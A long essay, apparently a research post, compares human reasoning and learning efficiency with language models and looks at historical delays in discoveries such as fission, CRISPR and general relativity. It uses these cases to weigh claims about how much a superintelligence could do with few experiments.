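### Everyday predictions

Few people have practice with bags of chips. In *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) asked 350 undergraduates about more familiar things. For example, students had to guess the final total for a film that had taken $10 million so far, and the length of a poem from which a friend had quoted line 5. Other questions concerned life spans, film running times, terms in the US House of Representatives, cakes in the oven, time on hold to a box office, marriages and pharaohs' reigns. The students were told not to make complicated calculations.

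To find the best possible answers, the researchers used real data as priors, including the takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems. They assumed that the student was equally likely to encounter something at any point in its course, so if its full length is T, the probability of encountering it at a particular point is proportional to 1/T. Multiplying this by the prior gives the relative probability of every possible T, and the best guess is the median of that distribution.

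The right rule depends on the shape of the prior. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous sums, and for such a distribution the best guess of the final total is a fixed multiple of the amount so far, in this case about 1.5. A film that has made $6 million should finish with about $9 million, and one that has made $40 million with about $60 million. The same rule would fail for life spans, since it would predict that a 75-year-old man will live to 112. Life spans cluster around 75, so 75 is a reasonable guess for a man of 18, 39 or 51. For terms in the House, the best rule is to add a constant number of years to the time already served.

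The students' median answers followed the appropriate rule in each case. Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not distinguish the answers from the optimum for life spans, film running times, box-office takings, poem lengths and terms in the House, and the answers for cake baking times were close to it. The marriage question didn't work as a test because 52% of the students answered "forever". Waiting times didn't either, because nobody was sure of their true distribution.

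The pharaohs are the most useful case because the students reasoned well from a false belief about how long pharaohs reigned. They knew the right kind of rule but had the wrong number in it. If a pharaoh has reigned for 11 years, the historical data imply a total of about 17.5, and the students guessed too high. When the researchers asked 35 others how long a pharaoh typically reigned, the median answer was 30 years. A prior based on that answer gives a total of about 23.4, close to what the first group had guessed.

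These results describe the group better than they describe any one student. Each student saw only one version of a question, and the optimal answers were medians over many students. In a reply with the same main title, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) suggested that the accuracy came chiefly from combining people, and constructed simple rules of thumb as an alternative. If each student had remembered just a couple of films, for example, individual guesses would have been erratic, but many of the errors would have cancelled out in the median. The original study is therefore good evidence that a crowd can hold an accurate prior, but much weaker evidence that a single person can. Even psychologists who favour Bayesian models rarely claim that people behave optimally. Griffiths (2012) calls the study a rare case in which such a model supports that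 view, and says the models normally serve to generate hypotheses.

### Learning a language

Children learn their first language from far less data than AI systems do. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that a child hears at most about a million words a month, or 60 million by the age of five. Where people speak less to children, the figure may be only 6 million. A 20-year-old who reads a lot may have taken in 400 million words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese language model of that name was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. That is about half a million times the upper estimate for a five-year-old.

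The model also learns far more than a five-year-old knows, including mathematics and computer code, so the ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency. A fairer test trains a model on as many words as a child encounters and measures only abilities a child has. BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, does roughly this. Entrants may train a model on up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes a new rule that limits a model to about ten passes through its text.

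A common test of grammar uses pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks", and counts how often a language model gives the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared results from several years and found that the best scores were 81% for models trained on 10 million words and 86% for those trained on 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and children reach an adult level by about age five, after hearing some 50 million words. The 2026 competition had not closed the gap by September, when *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reported that the best English score posted so far was 80.75%, from a model trained on about 100 million words.

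The models are not far behind people on common constructions, but they do much worse on the rarer ones that linguists find most revealing. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on a test of these, and it hardly beat guessing at forming questions, even when trained on several times as much text. This helps explain why researchers judge the competition differently. Wilcox and colleagues (2025), who organised it, conclude that models can learn robust generalisations from about as many words as a person encounters, though not yet in the way people do. Bazin and colleagues stress the failures, and add that speech addressed to children did not consistently help the models more than Wikipedia did. If so, children's success probably doesn't come from hearing especially instructive sentences.

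Grammar is also one of the easier things to learn from text. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on transcripts of what individual children heard, found acceptable progress on grammar but slower progress on meaning and knowledge of the world. Charpentier and colleagues looked into giving competition models some of their tests through written prompts alone, without extra training on each task, and concluded that models trained on so little text do not reliably develop the ability to learn from a prompt. A child who has heard even less can learn the rules of a new board game. Humans have a very large advantage in this kind of learning, which is closer to what scientists do than choosing between two sentences.

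Children also become more efficient at learning words as they get older. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months. In the model, κ describes how fast the evidence for a word builds up with age. If κ is 1, being 10% older raises the odds that a child uses a given word by 10%. The estimates for children were between 10.6 and 13.3, so being 10% older multiplied the odds by nearly three or more. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat "ibex" after hearing it a few times at the zoo. Language models trained on speech to children had a κ of about 1, so their learning did not accelerate.

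Some of the acceleration must come from a growing brain, better memory and easier pronunciation. But some may come from the words and grammar a child already knows, which narrow down what a new word could mean. In that case, what children have already learned helps them form better hypotheses about new words, much as training helps a physicist learn more from a measurement than a beginner would.

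Evolution may have done the same before birth, which makes it hard to say how efficient children are. Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears are consistent with infinitely many grammars, so the child must start with innate constraints that exclude most of them. In Bayesian terms, the child has an informative prior. A language model usually starts from random numbers, so its training has to supply what a child gets from both evolution and experience. Counting the words a child hears leaves out the information that natural selection accumulated over earlier generations, as well as sight, touch and conversation. For such reasons, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats any comparison of word counts as a rough illustration.

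Researchers can test on a small scale whether better starting assumptions replace data. In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) trained models on piano music, artificial grammars or other patterns without natural language before training them on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best of these models needed only about 60% of the usual amount of data to predict text equally well, even counting the music or artificial sentences. But they did no better on tests of grammar and knowledge, and extra English text was more useful than any of the substitutes. The experiment supports the idea that better starting assumptions can save data, but the saving is far too small to explain a gap of several orders of magnitude.

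None of these studies compares a child with an ideal learner, because nobody can calculate how few words an ideal learner would need. They show that it is physically possible to learn from much less data than today's language models use, but they don't show how little data a better mind than ours would need.

### From these tasks to science

Across these experiments, people come close to the ideal when evolution or practice has already given them the right hypotheses, such as which pattern to look for in the speckle or how films' takings are usually distributed. They do badly when they must consciously combine evidence by an unfamiliar rule, or when an object might appear in many positions. Scientists often have the harder task of weighing many unfamiliar hypotheses, so they would probably also do badly if they relied on intuition. However, this extrapolates from experiments that used only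 two bags of chips and four solid shapes.

Edwards's result doesn't imply that laboratories waste half or more of their data, because scientists can use statistical software to multiply probabilities correctly. The weakness he found is more likely to matter in judgements that researchers usually make without a calculation, such as whether twenty studies with different methods together justify abandoning a theory.

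Combining scientists' opinions will cancel many of their mistakes if the mistakes are independent, as may have happened with the students' guesses about films. It doesn't help when everybody shares the same false belief. The median guess about pharaohs stayed too high however many students contributed to it, and combining opinions likewise wouldn't correct a wrong assumption that a whole field had learned from the same textbooks.

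The efficiency figures also limit how much a better reasoner could gain, but only on tasks like these. At 50% efficiency, perfect analysis would halve the data required, and even at 3% it would cut the data by a factor of about 33. But in the perception and poker-chip experiments, the researchers told people which possibilities to consider. Yudkowsky's claim that Einstein fell immensely far short of the ideal is mainly about thinking of the right theory, which these experiments can't measure. A physicist in 1900 who analysed every observation perfectly still couldn't have chosen general relativity from the existing theories of gravity, because nobody had thought of it yet.

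## How long has evidence waited for someone to understand it?

The history of science gives some evidence of how good people are at thinking of the right theory. In several famous cases, scientists had the relevant observations for years before anybody understood them. If the idea was all that was missing, better minds could have made these discoveries much sooner.

A deductive overhang is the set of conclusions that existing data support but nobody has drawn. In *Terence Tao*, an interview with the mathematician, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that this overhang may be much bigger in many fields than people realise. He had been learning how astronomers worked out the distances to the Moon, the Sun and the stars from a few simple observations, and wondered whether someone with the right insight might learn as much from other data.

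Tao replied that astronomers learned to extract as much information as possible from their observations because data was, and still is, their bottleneck. He thinks researchers in general do too little of this. As an example, he recalled a study that estimated how often scientists read the papers they cite by counting how often the same typing error appeared in different reference lists. The repeated errors suggested that people were copying the reference without checking the original.

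If scarce data made astronomers good at analysis, the overhang may be larger in fields where data are easy to collect, because researchers there can gather more instead of thinking harder about what they have. But analyzing a small data set intensively can also produce false conclusions. Tao gives the example of Johann Bode, who promoted a simple numerical pattern in the distances of the six known planets from the Sun. Uranus fitted the pattern, and so did Ceres, which filled a gap between Mars and Jupiter. Then astronomers discovered Neptune, which was far from the predicted distance. Yet Kepler had found his third law of planetary motion, which is correct, from the same six planets.

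### Natural selection

Isaac Newton published the *Principia* in 1687, and Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Patel asks why Darwin's theory, which seems simpler, came 172 years later. After reading Darwin, the biologist Thomas Huxley thought he had been stupid not to think of the idea himself. Nobody seems to have said the same about Newton's theory of gravity.

The Roman poet Lucretius had only part of the idea in the first century BC, although Patel traces it back to him, which would make the delay nearly two thousand years. His poem describes the young Earth producing all sorts of creatures and says that those that could not feed or breed died out. It doesn't describe one species gradually turning into another, which is what Darwin set out to explain.

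Darwin also had evidence that Lucretius lacked. He used fossils, the experience of animal breeders, and his observations of where species lived, made on a voyage from 1831 to 1836. Charles Lyell's *Principles of Geology*, published from 1830 to 1833, persuaded him that the Earth was old enough for very slow changes to add up. Darwin had the main idea by 1838, after reading Thomas Malthus on population growth. If the evidence became sufficient in the 1830s, only a few years passed before Darwin had the idea, and another twenty before he published it. The evidence was arguably sufficient earlier, since Malthus wrote in 1798 and breeders had been selecting animals for centuries.

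Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner, described natural selection in 1831 in an appendix to a book about timber for warships, and hardly anybody noticed. Patel argues that natural selection was accepted slowly because the evidence for it is cumulative and concerns the past, whereas Newton could check his equations against the Moon's orbit. Tao adds that Darwin persuaded people by writing in plain language and bringing together many scattered facts, even though he could not explain heredity.

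### A rule for finding the cause of a delay

Huxley's remark shows that natural selection is easy to understand once somebody has explained it, but not that the idea was easy to find or that the evidence had long been sufficient. People who already know an answer easily overlook the tools and observations that earlier scientists lacked.

To correct for this, one can list everything the discoverers used to reach and confirm their conclusion, including observations, instruments and laboratory methods. The evidence became sufficient, or at least obtainable, when the last of these became available. Any delay before that date was a wait for data or tools. Any delay after it was due to a lack of thought if nobody had proposed the idea, or to neglect or disbelief if somebody had and others ignored or rejected it.

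The rule probably underestimates how much better thinking could have helped, for two reasons. It is based only on the route the discoverers took, and a cleverer scientist might have found another route using older tools. It also assumes that each tool's arrival date was fixed, although some tools came late because nobody had thought of them.

### Nuclear fission

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons, hoping to make element 93, the first element beyond uranium. Most of the lighter elements they had tried absorbed a neutron and then turned into the next element up. According to *迟来的原子核裂变* (Zuo 2015), a Chinese digest of an article by the physicist J. Michael Pearson, the group expected the uranium to produce radioactivity with one half-life but found at least four. Fermi studied the activity with a 13-minute half-life and showed that it did not come from any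 element between 86 and 92. He was convinced that a neutron could not knock anything heavier than an alpha particle out of a nucleus, so he didn't check for elements much lighter than uranium and concluded that he had probably made element 93.

The neutrons were splitting the uranium nuclei, a possibility that the German chemist Ida Noddack raised in September 1934. Physics Today's *Ida Noddack* (2016) quotes her suggestion that "it is conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments". She did not propose a mechanism or do the experiment herself, and the leading researchers ignored her.

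In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium (element 56) where they had expected elements close to uranium. Hahn wrote to Lise Meitner, a former colleague who had fled to Sweden, and she and her nephew Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus had split. Frisch confirmed this by experiment in January 1939. The two reports he and Meitner prepared for *Nature* were the first to use the term "fission" for the reaction, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation.

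Hahn and Strassmann used a neutron source, paraffin to slow the neutrons, Geiger counters and chemical separation. The most recent advance they relied on was the effect of slow neutrons, which Fermi's group had discovered in October 1934. Frisch's detector, an ionisation chamber, was not new either. By the rule, the evidence for fission was obtainable from late 1934, so the delay was about four years. Noddack had already published the idea, so the cause was mainly disbelief. Segrè, who took part in the first Rome experiments, counts from those and puts the delay at almost five years in *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989).

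Physicists and chemists made separate mistakes that supported each other. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, stresses the physicists' errors and bad luck. For example, the Rome group once tested uranium in a chamber that could have detected the fragments, but the foil they had used to block the metal's natural radiation also blocked the fragments. Sime (2015), in *Lise Meitner and the discovery of fission*, replies that chemists wrongly expected the elements beyond uranium to behave like transition metals. For four years, this error helped convince Hahn and others that the fission fragments were new heavy elements. Pearson accepts the point but doubts that a correct periodic table would have made Fermi take Noddack seriously, because he had already passed over the warning in the number of half-lives.

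Even an excellent reasoner could not have been sure of fission from the Rome results of 1934, because several new heavy elements decaying into one another would also have produced several half-lives. But such a reasoner would have thought fission likely enough to justify looking for lighter elements. The decisive experiment would still have been necessary, but better judgement would have brought it forward by about four years.

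### CRISPR

Amodei uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR as evidence that greater intelligence could greatly speed up biology. He estimates that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually of a new tool or technique, and that these discoveries could come at least ten times as fast with many more talented researchers. One of his reasons is that scientists often could have made them years earlier. He writes that CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, had been known since the 1980s, but people took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

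Scientists in the 1980s knew much less than this suggests. In 1987 Yoshizumi Ishino and his colleagues reported a strange stretch of DNA in the bacterium *E. coli*. The same sequence of 29 letters appeared five times, separated by 32-letter "spacers" that all differed from one another. Nobody knew that it had anything to do with immunity. In *History of CRISPR-Cas from Encounter with a Mysterious Repeated Sequence*, Ishino, Krupovic and Forterre (2018) write that it was "hardly possible to predict" its function at the time, because scientists had sequenced too little DNA, especially from viruses and other mobile genetic elements.

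*The Heroes of CRISPR*, by Eric Lander, describes how the answer emerged. Lander led the Broad Institute, which was in a patent dispute over CRISPR, and WBUR (2016) reported a "major backlash" against the article. But its main dates agree with those in the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2020* (2020).

Francisco Mojica, a Spanish microbiologist, had found similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and published them in 1993. Over the next decade researchers proposed several functions for them, all wrong. Mojica searched DNA databases for matches to the spacers and found none. He tried again in August 2003, when the databases were larger. Within a week he had checked 4,500 spacers, and 88 resembled known sequences. Two-thirds of those matched viruses or plasmids, which are loops of DNA that can pass between bacteria. He realised that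 the spacers were a record of past infections, which bacteria used to protect themselves.

Mojica's results show that nobody could have concluded much from Ishino's sequence in 1987. Only about 2% of Mojica's spacers matched a known sequence in the databases of 2003. Ishino's sequence had four spacers between its five repeats, so if they were typical, the chance that at least one would have matched was about 8%, even with those later databases.

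Turning this insight into a usable tool took several more steps. Scientists at a company that made yogurt cultures proved in 2007 that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses. In 2008 Luciano Marraffini and Erik Sontheimer showed that it attacks DNA, and predicted that people might use it for genome editing. In 2010 another group showed that a protein called Cas9 does the cutting. In 2011 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jörg Vogel and their colleagues reported an unexpected small RNA molecule, tracrRNA. Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna found that purified Cas9 cut DNA only when they added both tracrRNA and the RNA that carries the spacer sequence. They published this in 2012, and in January 2013 two groups reported editing the genomes of human cells.

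By the rule, the evidence for the immune function became sufficient once the databases had grown enough, at some point before August 2003. Mojica then found the answer in a week. Getting it published took him another 18 months, because four journals rejected the paper and review and revision at a fifth took a year. For editing, the last missing ingredient was tracrRNA, which was discovered with newly available sequencing machines. Scientists first edited human cells about two years after that discovery was reported, and they spent most of that time in the laboratory.

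Most of the 26 years between Ishino's paper and the editing of human cells were spent waiting for data and doing experiments that depended on earlier ones. Marraffini and Sontheimer saw that CRISPR might edit genes only a year after the experiment that proved what CRISPR was for.

More or better researchers might still have saved some of the time. Mojica had hardly any money or laboratory space when he began his search, and few others were working on the problem. Charpentier's computer analysis had picked out the region that produces tracrRNA before the new machines detected the RNA itself. This RNA is so abundant that an older laboratory method might have found it if someone had known it was important. But CRISPR gives Amodei's argument much less support than his summary suggests.

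### A radio burst and a fish-oil remedy

On 24 July 2001 the Parkes radio telescope in Australia recorded a burst of radio waves that lasted less than five milliseconds. Nobody noticed it until 2007, when David Narkevic, a student working with the astronomer Duncan Lorimer, found it in the archive. It was the first known fast radio burst. The lower frequencies had arrived later than the higher ones, as happens when radio waves pass through thin gas in space. The delay was too long for the gas in our galaxy to explain, so the burst had probably come from far outside the galaxy.

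The recordings came from a search for pulsars, which astronomers usually find by the regular repetition of their pulses. A search for repetition misses a single burst, however bright. In 2006 astronomers reported stars that emit occasional isolated pulses, which gave Lorimer's team a reason to search old recordings for such pulses. Methods for finding single pulses already existed in 2001, so by the rule most of the six-year delay came from a shortage of thought, even though Tao considers astronomers the best at this kind of work.

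But a single burst did not convince everyone. The same telescope picked up similar signals from Earth, which astronomers later traced to a microwave oven. Many astronomers did not accept fast radio bursts as real until 2013, after another team reported four more. Thinking more carefully about the original recording could not have removed that doubt.

The evidence about fish oil was in print, but in two sets of papers that nobody had read together. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, studied 25 articles about the effects of fish oil on blood and 34 about Raynaud's disease, in which cold causes small blood vessels in the fingers to narrow sharply. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, patients with Raynaud's tend to have viscous blood and platelets that clump together, and fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces both.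 Swanson therefore proposed in 1986 that fish oil might help them. Much of the research on fish oil and blood dates from the 1970s and early 1980s, so the evidence had probably waited no more than about a decade.

Swanson called such unnoticed links "undiscovered public knowledge". *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* applies the phrase to overlooked findings in fields whose researchers don't know of one another. Swanson later found a similar link between magnesium and migraine. His work started a field called literature-based discovery, in which researchers use software to look for more such links.

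Swanson had found a promising hypothesis, but doctors still had to test it. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes a trial in which 32 patients took capsules of either fish oil or olive oil without knowing which. In a letter to a journal, Swanson quoted the researchers' early conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The full results showed a benefit only for patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease.

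The link also looks more obvious now than it would have at the time. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* used software to list everything indirectly connected to Raynaud's in the medical literature. Fish oil ranked 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a more elaborate measure. The facts alone did not make it stand out, though a better reasoner might have ranked it much higher.

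### How common are long delays?

Authors choose famous cases because the delays are striking, so these cases cannot show how often delays happen. Studies of "sleeping beauties", papers that attract few citations for years and then suddenly many, are more systematic. Anthony van Raan, the information scientist who coined the term in 2004, chose thresholds for how long a paper went with few citations and how few it received. He found that about 0.01% of papers met them, according to Works in Progress' *Waking up science's sleeping beauties*.

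Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, used a measure without thresholds on 22 million papers from more than a century. They draw a straight line from the number of citations a paper received in its first year to the number it received in its best year. They then add up how far the paper fell below that line each year:

B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ),

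where cₜ is the number of citations in year t and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper whose citations rise steadily has a B of 0. If a paper has no citations in years 0 to 9 and ten in year 10, which is its best, the line rises by one each year and B is 0 + 1 + 2 + … + 9, or 45.

Herbert Freundlich's 1906 paper on how substances in solution stick to surfaces has the highest score, 11,600. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. Ke and colleagues found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers, so they concluded that delayed recognition is not exceptional. Among the 1,000 papers with the highest scores, about 80% received at least three-quarters of their citations from other fields. This fits Swanson's view that useful knowledge often goes unnoticed because the people who need it work in a different field.

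However, a paper can sleep for a long time even if people understand it. Thirteen of the 15 highest-scoring papers awoke between 1994 and 2007, and many of them concern surfaces, thin films or tiny particles. Some clustering is inevitable, since papers that sleep longer score higher and the data end in 2011. But nanotechnology was also growing fast in those years and gave researchers new uses for old results. A 1958 recipe for graphite oxide awoke in 2007, three years after physicists reported isolating graphene, which chemists can make from graphite oxide. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on a statistical method now called principal component analysis awoke in 2002, when computers had made the calculations easy. *Kissed by a prince* (Physics Today, 2015) also describes physics papers that lay dormant until experimental techniques improved.

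Citations can also give the wrong date. By this measure, the 1935 paper in which Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen questioned whether quantum mechanics was complete awoke in 1994. But John Bell had used their argument to derive his theorem in 1964, and physicists had tested it experimentally by the early 1980s.

The existence of sleeping beauties doesn't imply that most neglected papers are valuable. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (van Raan, 2015) reports that a deeply neglected paper's chance of awakening falls rapidly the longer it sleeps. Filippo Radicchi, one of Ke's co-authors, told Nature (2015) that a paper with no citations after ten years will probably never have any. But we can't use citation counts to detect good ideas that everybody is still ignoring or ideas that nobody has had.

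### Unconceived alternatives

The philosopher Kyle Stanford tried to estimate from history how many such ideas there are. His 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported just as well as the ones they accepted. His main examples concern heredity. In 1868 Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. According to Stanford, Darwin never seriously considered that parents and children might resemble each other because both develop from the same hereditary material. August Weismann later based his theory on that idea, and Stanford argues that Weismann missed other possibilities too. If even the best scientists fail in this way, today's theories probably have serious rivals that nobody has thought of.

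Michael Devitt, another philosopher, replied in 2011 that scientists' methods and instruments have improved greatly, so the failures of the 19th century are a poor guide to the present. Stanford has answered that modern science may be worse at finding radical alternatives, because peer review and competition for grants discourage researchers from straying far from accepted ideas. The journals that turned down Mojica's paper may be an example, although scientists accepted his conclusion within a few years.

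If Stanford is right, better thinkers would find many more plausible theories. But the rival theories he describes fit the existing evidence about as well as the accepted ones, so scientists would still need to run an experiment whose result depends on which theory is true. Noddack's readers failed to do this in 1934.

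## What happens when theory runs ahead of observation?

Physicists have sometimes found the right theory before anyone could make the observation to confirm it. The best-known example is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Albert Einstein completed in November 1915. In this theory, matter curves space and time, and planets and falling objects follow the straightest paths the curvature allows. Yudkowsky uses it as his main example of how much a good mind can do with little data, so it matters what data Einstein had and why the theory took him so long.

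### What Einstein had to go on

Einstein began with a conflict between two theories. His special theory of relativity, published in 1905, implies that no influence can travel faster than light. But in Newton's theory, the Sun's pull on the Earth would change instantly if the Sun moved.

He also had a well-tested fact that Newton's theory did not explain: an object's inertial mass (how hard it is to accelerate) equals its gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it). This is why heavy and light objects fall at the same rate in a vacuum. By 1909 the physicist Loránd Eötvös had confirmed the equality to about one part in a hundred million.

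According to Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, Einstein required a new theory of gravity to agree with Newton's where gravity is weak and objects move slowly, conserve energy and momentum, and explain why inertial and gravitational mass are equal. He also wanted its laws to take the same form for every observer, including accelerating ones. Very few equations meet all these conditions. The mathematics for writing them already existed, because Bernhard Riemann had described curved spaces in 1854 and others had since worked out how to calculate with them.

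Finally, astronomers couldn't fully explain Mercury's orbit. Its perihelion, the point where the planet comes closest to the Sun, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explained all but about 43 arcseconds of this movement per century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). As titotal points out, astronomers had needed centuries of precise telescope observations to detect such a small discrepancy.

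Special relativity was the last of these essentials to arrive, so by the rule used above for dating delays, the ten-year delay from 1905 to 1915 was due to the thinking that remained to be done.

### From 1907 to 1915

In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in a closed, accelerating room would feel exactly the same as a person at rest in a gravitational field, which is the equivalence principle. A ray of light crossing the accelerating room would seem to curve, so gravity should bend light too. Light leaving a massive body should also become slightly redder, an effect called gravitational redshift.

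Einstein then worked mainly on quantum physics until 1911, when he saw that astronomers might be able to measure the bending. He predicted that starlight just grazing the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds, according to the Einstein Papers Project's *Introduction to Volume 9*. This was half the right value, because he had allowed for the effect of gravity on time but not for the curvature of space.

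Einstein moved to Zürich in August 1912 and asked a mathematician friend, Marcel Grossmann, for help. Grossmann found Riemann's work and the later methods based on it. Within months Einstein had written down equations that match the final theory wherever gravity is weak. He rejected them because they implied that space is slightly curved even around an ordinary mass at rest, and he was convinced that this would contradict Newton's theory. But the curvature has almost no effect on slow-moving objects, so there was no contradiction. Straumann estimates that this mistake delayed him by almost three years.

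In 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, which historians call the *Entwurf*, or draft. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (Weinstein, 2022) describes how Einstein and another friend, the engineer Michele Besso, tested it on Mercury. Their first answer, 1,821 arcseconds per century, was far too large because Einstein had used a wrong figure for the Sun's mass. The corrected answer was 18, less than half of what astronomers observed.

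Einstein kept the theory anyway and told nobody about the result. Weinstein suggests that Einstein hoped further terms would make up the difference, because he believed he had confirmed the theory in a related problem about rotation. Meanwhile, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström had proposed a simpler theory, which also failed to explain Mercury's orbit. In Nordström's theory, gravity did not bend light, but nobody had tested this, and the existing evidence was not enough to choose between the two theories.

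In September 1915 Einstein found that his calculation about rotation had contained a mistake. He gave up the draft theory and returned to the approach he had abandoned in 1912. On 18 November he presented a new calculation for Mercury. Each time the planet completes an orbit, its perihelion should advance by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a the orbit's average radius (half its longest diameter) and e a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. The planet goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the total is 43 arcseconds. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, give the observed value at the time as 45, with an uncertainty of 5. Astronomers had already measured every quantity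 in the formula, so Einstein had nothing he could adjust to make the answer fit.

Einstein could do the calculation within days because he reused the method he and Besso had developed, as *Einstein's Working Sheets and His Search For a Unified Field Theory* (2019) explains. The new theory also included the curvature of space he had wrongly ruled out, which doubled the predicted bending of light to about 1.7 arcseconds. He published the final equations on 25 November.

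### Waiting for an eclipse

Astronomers could check the bending of light only during a total eclipse, when stars near the Sun become visible. In 1912 the Berlin astronomer Erwin Freundlich hoped to find the answer in photographs of earlier eclipses. Lick Observatory in California agreed to send him copies of its own, but neither he nor anyone else got a publishable result from such pictures. Rain ruined an attempt in Brazil that October. In August 1914 Freundlich led an expedition to the Crimea, where the Russians interned him because war had just broken out, and clouds blocked the view of the American and Argentine teams.

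Brush (2010) notes in *Theory and Experiment in the Quantum-Relativity Revolution* that an accurate measurement of the bending of starlight in 1914 would have given twice the value Einstein was then predicting. That result would have embarrassed Einstein, but it would also have counted against both his draft theory and Nordström's a year before he found his own mistake. He might have questioned his assumption about flat space sooner, so the lack of data may have delayed the theory as well as the test.

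The eclipse of 29 May 1919 was unusually long, and the Sun was in front of a cluster of bright stars. Frank Dyson, Britain's Astronomer Royal, organised expeditions to Sobral in Brazil and to Príncipe, an island off West Africa, where Arthur Eddington made the observations. The observers had to distinguish between no bending of starlight, bending of 0.87 arcseconds (Einstein's earlier figure, calculated more accurately) and bending of 1.75 arcseconds. Two sets of photographs supported 1.75. A third set, blurred images from a telescope at Sobral, gave a result closer to 0.87, and Dyson's team discarded it.

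In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the discarded photographs were as good as the others, and accused Eddington of bias. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reanalysed the data and concluded that the original analysis was sound and the 1980 one was not. Observations of the 1922 eclipse also agreed with Einstein.

### Did the wait hold anything up?

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an article on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses this history to argue that a superintelligence would need few experiments. It says that general relativity was not tested on new data for eight years, but that this "didn't block any real scientific progress". It argues that Mercury's orbit had already shown that the theory was "clearly correct", and that scientists failed to count that evidence only because astronomers had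 collected it before Einstein proposed his theory.

The gap between prediction and observation was eight years only if it is counted from the 1911 prediction, which was wrong. The finished theory was tested after three and a half years.

Mercury's orbit was good evidence for Einstein's theory. Suppose a wrong theory with nothing to adjust was equally likely to predict any figure from 0 to 100 arcseconds. It would come within 5 of the observed value about one time in ten, so the match should multiply the odds in favour of Einstein's theory by nearly ten. Someone who had given the theory a 1% chance would then give it about 8 or 9%, and someone who had started at 50% would be about 90% sure. The range of 0 to 100 is only a guess, but the example shows why sensible people could disagree in 1916. Those who understood how few equations met Einstein's requirements had reason to start with a higher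 probability.

There was also evidence against the theory. By early 1919, nearly all experts on the Sun's spectrum thought their measurements were incompatible with the predicted redshift. The Einstein Papers Project calls this "a tie, as it were", with Mercury supporting the theory and the redshift measurements against it. Astrophysicists later learned that other effects in the Sun had complicated the measurements, according to American Scientist's *Judging Einstein*, but a careful reasoner in 1919 could only have suspected this.

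Brush (1999), in *Why was Relativity Accepted?*, found that experts came to regard Mercury's orbit as stronger evidence for general relativity than the eclipse, so the claim that scientists ignored Mercury is largely wrong. Astronomers had failed for decades to explain the orbit in other ways, whereas somebody might still find another explanation for the newly discovered bending of light. In the technical literature after 1923, Brush found only one physicist who said explicitly that the bending was better evidence because Einstein had predicted it in advance. But this mostly shows what experts thought after the eclipse, and many of them might have paid little attention to the theory without the eclipse result.

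The article is right that some people were convinced early. Eddington believed the theory before he sailed to Príncipe, and Einstein had no doubts. But Einstein's confidence was weak evidence that the theory was correct. In the spring of 1915 he told a critic that he was more convinced than ever of an earlier draft of it, which he abandoned that autumn.

Even together, Einstein's three tests could not show that his theory was the only correct one. *Kant, Schlick and Friedman on Space, Time and Gravity* (2018) points out that the bending of light refuted Nordström's theory but could not verify Einstein's, since other theories might predict the same bending. In 1922 the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead published one that did. Gibbons and Will, in *On the Multiple Deaths of Whitehead's Theory of Gravity*, explain that, like Einstein's, it had no adjustable numbers, and that it gave the same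 answers for Mercury, the bending of light and the redshift. The first experimental evidence against it came in 1971. Whitehead's theory implied that distant matter would cause extra tides in the solid Earth, and sensitive gravity meters had found no sign of them. Until then, anyone who preferred Einstein's theory had to do so because it seemed simpler or more elegant.

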